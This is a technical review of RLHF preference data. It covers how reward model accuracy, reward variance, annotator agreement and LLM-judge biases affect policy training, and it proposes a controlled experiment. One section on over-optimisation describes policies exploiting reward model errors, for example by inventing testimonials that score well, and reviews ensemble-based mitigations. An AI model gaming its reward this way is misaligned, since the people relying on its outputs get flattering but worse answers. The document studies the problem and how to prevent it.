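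Reward model accuracy did matter when it was low. A reward model that did slightly worse than guessing left the policy's performance unchanged, and one that usually preferred wrong answers made the policy much worse. Gooding and Mansoor's least accurate reward model also produced the worst policy by ROUGE. Raising agreement may therefore help a policy when the original labels are very poor but add little once the reward model is reasonably good.

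The experiment probably understates the differences, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each policy after trying several training settings. A team without a reliable test for choosing checkpoints might benefit more from an accurate reward model. Still, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) similarly found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

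Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, go further and claim that moderately accurate reward models work best. They trained three sizes of T5 to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that had been trained for different numbers of steps.

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
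|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range. But the judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models they were helping to assess, so their errors could have changed the ranking. The middle of the range also contains more reward models than the very top, so it may have produced the best policies by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. In any case, the reward models' accuracy varied with how long they were trained, so the study isn't evidence that noisier labels help.

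The effect of accuracy also depends on how a team uses the scores. Picking the best of 16 responses to a prompt requires only their order, which is what accuracy measures. Selecting training data from many prompts requires scores that can be compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, one of which also learned each prompt's average rating. The version without the averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version was used to select the top 30% of all responses, the responses selected by the version without the averages had a mean helpfulness rating 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

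### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of responses it is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

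Here r̄(x) is the average reward of the policy's responses to prompt x. For example, suppose that a policy writes four responses equally often, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| D | 3 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
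| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

In a simple policy with a separate setting for each response, the first update changes each setting in proportion to the response's probability multiplied by how far its reward is above the average reward. For response D, this product is 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, with the first reward model and 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11, with the second. The policy's average true quality initially rises 24 times as fast with the second reward model, even though that model ranks B and C in the wrong order.

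Multiplying the first model's scores by 30 would remove this disadvantage, and engineers often rescale rewards. But rescaling helps less if most of the reward model's range covers responses the policy almost never produces. For example, if the model scores gibberish at −1, rescaling its scores to a standard range would still leave A, B, C and D close together.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback prompts. A larger reward model labelled all the pairs in place of humans. They varied how many of the reward models' training pairs came from the policy itself, and put all the rewards on the same scale.

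| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model built to combine perfect accuracy with low reward variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the policy's true improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance. A measure combining variance with accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy alone was negative, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback pairs. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the one built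 to be accurate with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is usually harmful. With longer training, the policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

It is unclear whether higher annotator agreement would raise or lower reward variance. In this experiment, pairs written by the policy gave the highest variance. Two responses from the same policy are often close in quality, so people would probably disagree about many of them, and an agreement filter would discard those pairs. But Lin and colleagues' model-based filter made reward models more confident and improved the policies. Wrong labels also bring scores closer together (section 3), as Shen and colleagues saw on RewardBench, though rescaling restores the gaps if they all shrink by the same factor.

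### Over-optimisation

As training continues, a policy may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The measured reward then keeps rising while the quality, as people would judge it, levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

An accuracy test can easily miss the errors responsible. Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw, such as an invented testimonial, that the reward model scores far above everything else. Only about 0.2% of test pairs would contain such a response. But a flawed response would win 1.6% of the time when the reward model chooses the best of 16 responses, and 63% of the time when it chooses the best of 1,000.

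Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested how label noise affects this process. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They trained much smaller reward models on both versions and used them to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, or to train a policy with PPO.

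They compared single reward models with ensembles of five, whose members learned from the same labels but with different random seeds. One kind of ensemble used the average of the five scores and another used the lowest. The third subtracted a penalty when the five scores disagreed:

$$R = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

Ensembles improved the final quality of best-of-n selection by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The gain with flipped labels may be larger partly because single reward models trained on them left more room for improvement. Averaging the ensemble's scores prevented over-optimisation only with clean labels, while the two more cautious methods prevented it with both.

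When PPO used a single reward model trained on data with some flipped labels, it needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and that penalty also limited the policy's improvement. With a conservative ensemble of reward models, a penalty of 0.01 was enough. These results support raising agreement when the disagreement comes from mistakes, but they also show that a team can get much of the same protection against over-optimisation by using an ensemble, without correcting any labels.

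Coste and colleagues chose 25% noise because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. But if random errors cause that disagreement, only about 15% of labels are wrong, so the experiment probably used more noise than is usual.

Some of the harm may also come from having less information. By the formula in section 3, 46,000 pairs with 25% wrong labels carry about as much information as 11,500 clean pairs, and smaller datasets make over-optimisation worse. A filter that removed every wrong label but kept only a quarter of the pairs would gain nothing on this measure.

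### Generalisation and variety

RLHF itself may help models handle new prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better out of distribution than supervised fine-tuning but produced less varied outputs. They didn't compare levels of annotator agreement, so their result doesn't show whether RLHF would keep this advantage with preference data filtered for agreement.

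In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training data had diverse prompts, and much of its apparent memorisation came from using the same prompt wording throughout. If variety matters as much for preference data, a filter that removes some kinds of prompts could hurt performance on new prompts more than the wrong labels it discards would have. DMAPO outperformed the methods it was compared with on chat prompts from a new source despite its very strict filter, but those methods had been trained on different responses.

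The loss of variety in outputs is also partly avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a method that made summaries by two small Llama models 14–18% more varied on average than ordinary PPO did, while keeping a good balance between variety and quality.

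## Independent evaluators and the design of a fair comparison

A reward model's score depends on the test labels as well as on the model. Suppose that a reward model prefers the better response on a share a of test pairs, and that a share t of the test labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model matches the label whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-t) + (1-a)t$$

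A reward model that is right on 85% of pairs scores 74% when 16% of the test labels are wrong and 81.5% when 5% are wrong. A team that cleaned its training and test data together could therefore report a gain of almost eight points even if the cleaner training data had no effect. Cleaning with an agreement filter would raise the score further because it also removes many of the hardest test pairs.

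As with the training labels in section 3, unrelated errors shrink differences without reversing them. With 16% wrong labels, a true two-point difference between models evaluated on the same test shrinks to about 1.4 points.

Some benchmark labels seem fairly accurate. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students relabelled 50 RewardBench items that the ten best models had most often got wrong. Wrong labels should be especially common among such items, yet the paper reports 98% agreement. The older pairs in Prior Sets, where HelpSteer2 lost its advantage, probably contain many more errors.

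### Tests that share the training data's habits

Test labels can reverse the ranking of two models if they reflect the same annotator habit as the training labels. Suppose two reward models are each right on 85% of ordinary pairs, which make up 70% of the total. On the other 30%, one model has learned from its annotators to choose the longer response, which is better only half the time. The table shows how both models would score if all annotators mislabeled 16% of pairs at random, except where the habit decides the label.

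| | True accuracy | New annotators label the test | Training annotators label the test | Training annotators, two labels must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the length habit | 74.5% | 66.7% | 81.7% | 89.0% |
| Reward model without it | 85.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

The worse model leads by 15 points when its own annotators label the test set, and by more than 18 when the test set is also filtered for agreement. Shared guidelines have a similar effect. If annotators are instructed to prefer the shorter response in a tie, a reward model trained on their labels will do better on test labels that follow the same guideline.

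Benchmark builders often filter test items by annotator agreement. For the preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues dropped items on which three annotators gave three different answers or most saw no difference. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a test without the dropped items can't show whether training on disputed pairs helps a reward model judge responses of similar quality.

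*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave one model an advantage by taking its training and test labels from the same project. People compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Qwen3-8B, trained on some of these comparisons, predicted the rest better than eight much larger models that had no such training. No conversation appeared in both training and test, so memorisation can't explain the result. But Qwen may have learned how these particular annotators used the "tie" option or where they liked advertisements, which wouldn't necessarily help it predict other people's choices.

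A language-model judge can also share tendencies with the model that selected or wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that, in most comparisons, judges strongly favoured models trained on text that the same judge had generated. In the DMAPO experiments, Yao and colleagues report one score from the same family of evaluators that labelled their data, and warn that this score isn't independent. On that score, a model trained on random responses beat the original Mistral 78% of the time, although it did worse than the original on MT-Bench.

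Judges also overlook mistakes they would make themselves. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), this inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same provider. But some apparent favouritism is poor judgement on difficult questions. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for how capable each judge was, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on a set of maths problems. On the MMLU general-knowledge test, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

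### How often language-model judges agree with people

Agreement between LLM judges and people varies widely by task. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), no combination of model and prompt reached a kappa above 0.245 on pairs of replies to hate speech. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue.

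Some studies find that AI judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) found this in comparisons of research ideas, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found it in comparisons of conversations with AI assistants, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found it in comparisons of generated texts.

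| Study | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, ties included | 64–65% | 44% |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, ties excluded | 76% | 65% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, judge against the human majority | 72% | 56% |

These gaps don't mean that a judge predicts people's preferences better than another person would. As *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out, a majority vote removes some individual noise, so agreement with a majority isn't comparable to agreement between two people. If two people agree 56% of the time, one person may side with the majority as often as 67% of the time. The judge, at 72%, would then lead by 5 points rather than the 16 in the table.

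Ties can also make evaluators seem to disagree more than they do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and the human annotators preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons, the same rate as between two people. In most of their other disagreements, one called a tie and the other didn't. The two model judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, far more often than either matched a person. This could mean that the models are less noisy, but it could also mean that they share tastes that people don't.

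Agreement figures also don't show whether a judge's errors favour one policy. Suppose a new policy gives the better answer on a share θ of prompts, and the judge recognises its wins with probability q₁ and its losses with probability q₀. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship for a binary verdict, which here predicts a measured win rate of

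$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If the judge is right 80% of the time, whether the new policy wins or loses, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%. If the judge is instead biased toward the new policy's style, it might recognise 90% of that policy's wins but only 70% of its losses. When the two policies are equally good, this judge is still right 80% of the time, but the new policy's measured win rate is 60%.

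A team can correct for this by solving the equation for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's two accuracy rates from a smaller set of examples that people have also labelled. Those examples need to include answers from every policy under comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore describes comparisons between models as more fragile than scores for a single model. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that any errors in the human labels also carry over into the corrected result.

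The order of the answers can also cause errors. Even the most stable judges in *LLMAdBench* reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the two answers. The answers were nearly identical, so the rate is probably lower when one is clearly better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position. The two results are compatible, because a judge can be inconsistent without favouring either position on average.

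Judges may also have trouble with prompts that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that judges consistently pick a winner on such prompts, and unfairly penalise models that refuse unsafe requests or ask what a vague question means. They propose removing these prompts from benchmarks. A test of agreement filters would do better to keep them and report their results separately, because filtering may have its largest effects on these prompts.

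### Why several judges can count as one

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. From the average correlation ρ̄ between n judges, they calculate an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, they were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

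Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of the correlation among the three stronger judges. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges with unrelated errors and a measured accuracy of 92% would show a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of flipping labels on the ten weaker judges and found little change, but those judges make so many errors that a few wrong labels have little effect.

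The correlation affects significance tests, whatever its cause. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 pairs from one category and tested whether the ten judges preferred the reference answers. In 28% of samples, the result was significant only if they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations. Counting each pair once avoids treating correlated votes as independent.

### Length and formatting

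Soumik also measured how judges respond to style, using 50 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. A bias score of 1 means a judge always chose the formatted answer, and 0 means no preference. Four of the five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10.

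On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for the four judge models with strong preferences. The human figure has a margin of error of more than 12 points either way, so the gap could be much smaller for some judges. All five judge models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Length preferences varied more between judges. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to choose answers that Soumik had padded to almost three times their length, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

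Human judges have style preferences too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from the French public comparison site and found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, or 11.0% after adjustment for length and language. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with bold text would win about 54.6% of the time at the first figure and 52.6% at the second. A filter that only taught a policy to use more bold text could therefore appear to improve quality modestly.

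One way to check for this is to include style in the Bradley-Terry model. *RSI Arena* (2026) does this with four features: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. In outline, the model is

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here s is a model's strength, z contains the style features of its answer, and γ is the estimated effect of each feature. *WorldPM* (2025) found that adjusting for length made a bigger difference than adjusting for markdown when testing preference models.

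The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality, because a longer answer may win by including something useful. In *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusting for formatting did not clearly bring model rankings closer to other measures of capability or preference. Researchers should therefore report win rates with and without the adjustment.

A simpler check, from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), is to compare a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy where they preferred the shorter one. A large difference suggests that the judge relies on length. The same check works for reward models.

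### Differences to hold constant

Ten other differences between training sets can look like an effect of annotator agreement:

| What differs | Why it matters | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | A strict filter leaves fewer pairs | Train on equal numbers of pairs |
| Quality gap | People agree more when one response is much better | Compare sets with similar quality gaps |
| Prompt mix | Some topics cause more disagreement | Draw the same number of pairs from each topic |
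| Response source | Different models produce different kinds of responses | Use the same models for every set |
| Length difference | Annotators may agree because they all prefer longer responses | Match the sets by length difference |
| Annotator pool | Groups of annotators have different tastes | Have the same people label every set |
| Votes per item | More votes make majority labels more accurate | Collect the same number for every pair |
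| Labelling cost | The team also pays for labels it discards | Add a comparison at equal cost |
| Tuning effort | More attempts give a higher best score | Use the same search for every set |
| Random seed | Training varies by chance | Repeat training with new seeds and new draws of pairs |

Existing studies miss several of these controls. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment, the unanimous set was about a twentieth the size of the full set. For some methods in PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result, but they made only one attempt with the uncleaned data.

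At least some test pairs should come from the policy that the team plans to train, because accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, as Razin and colleagues note.

A preference dataset filtered for high agreement costs more per pair than an unfiltered one, so the two can't match in both size and cost. An experiment needs to compare them at equal size, to test whether high-agreement pairs are more useful, and again at equal cost, to test whether they are worth the higher price.

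### A proposed experiment

Researchers could start with a large pool of prompts from real users and two responses to each. At least five annotators would vote on every pair without seeing one another's choices. Separate raters would score each response on its own, and the difference between the average scores would estimate the quality gap. Using the votes for this estimate wouldn't work, because pairs with high agreement would appear to have wide gaps by definition.

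The researchers would then sort the pairs into narrow, medium and wide bands by quality gap. From each band, they would draw equal-sized sets matched for topic and length difference. The first four sets below would use the majority label.

| Training set | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | All five votes match | Majority of five |
| Mixed agreement | Equal numbers with votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 | Majority of five |
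| Random | Drawn without looking at the votes | Majority of five |
| High agreement, unmatched | All five votes match, drawn without regard to quality gap | Majority of five |
| First answers | Same pairs as the random set | One annotator's original choice |
| Reconsidered answers | Same pairs as the random set | The same annotator's choice after a second, careful reading |
| Equal cost | As many random pairs as the money for the high-agreement set would buy | One vote each |

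Comparing first answers with reconsidered answers isolates the effect of label errors. The prompts, responses and annotators stay the same, and an annotator who really prefers the less popular response can keep that choice, which a majority vote would overrule.

The high-agreement set would need a large pool. If each annotator in a band has a 75% chance of choosing the better response, all five will agree on 24% of the pairs. Getting 2,000 unanimous pairs would then require labeling about 8,400 pairs, or 42,000 votes. For the same number of votes, the equal-cost set could have 42,000 pairs, although these would also need more prompts and responses.

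In this example, as in the slip dataset, every pair is equally difficult, so pairs get unanimous votes only by chance. Researchers should therefore collect new votes on a sample from each set to see whether people really agree more on the high-agreement pairs. New quality ratings on the same sample would show whether the sets were successfully matched by quality gap.

The researchers would train a reward model and a policy on each set at least five times, drawing new pairs for each run. They would run the same search for training settings on every set and choose the settings using data separate from the final test.

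The final test would use prompts that nobody had filtered by agreement, some from the training sources and some from new ones. People who had not labelled any training data would compare the policies' answers in random order. The training annotators would also judge a sample, to show how much a policy benefits from matching their tastes. Rewording and repeating some prompts would measure consistency. Language-model judges could extend the test to more prompts after their verdicts on each policy had been checked against the human ones.

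### How many prompts the test needs

Let δ be the difference between a policy's true win rate and 50%. With one judgement per prompt and no ties, the number of prompts needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \tfrac14}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 inside the bracket comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The quarter is the variance of a two-way choice near 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for 90% power, 2.63/δ².

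| True win rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 784 | 1,052 |
| 52.5% | 3,136 | 4,208 |

With 200 prompts per dataset, as in Yeh and Li's comparison, a test can reliably detect a win rate of about 60% but will usually miss one of 55%. Ties raise the number of prompts needed. If a fifth of judgements are ties and the researchers discard them, detecting a 55% win rate among the rest takes 980 prompts.

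Small differences between models are common. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and found that 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. If most kinds of prompt are about equally informative, choosing prompts carefully won't greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. Researchers have rarely calculated that number in advance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed papers with human evaluations from a major language-processing conference and found only one that had done so.

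More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. The table above applies to two particular policies, but the experiment is meant to compare the datasets that produced them. Suppose that the true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the average is 55%. The total number of judgements for 80% power is then roughly:

| Runs per training set | Judgements in total |
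|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 13,000 |
| 5 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1,100 |

These figures are slightly too low, because three or five runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. Even so, five runs with 360 prompts each would be far more informative than one run with thousands of prompts.

### What each explanation predicts

The training sets above differ in ways that would separate the main explanations for an apparent benefit or harm from high agreement:

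| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fewer label errors help | Reconsidered answers beat first answers on the same pairs |
| The quality gap matters more than agreement | The unmatched high-agreement set differs from the random set, but the matched one doesn't |
| Disputed pairs teach something useful | The mixed set beats the high-agreement set, especially on close comparisons |
| Filtering gives better pairs but wastes labels | The high-agreement set beats the random set at equal size but loses to the equal-cost set |
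| Annotators share a habit | The high-agreement policy wins when the training annotators judge it, but not when new people do |
| People want different things | Some new judges consistently prefer the high-agreement policy and others consistently prefer its rival |
| The difference is due to chance | Policies trained on the same kind of set differ as much as policies trained on different kinds |

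Several explanations could be true at once. For example, reconsidered answers might beat first answers while the mixed set also beats the high-agreement set. It would then be best to correct the labels on disputed pairs and keep them in the training data.
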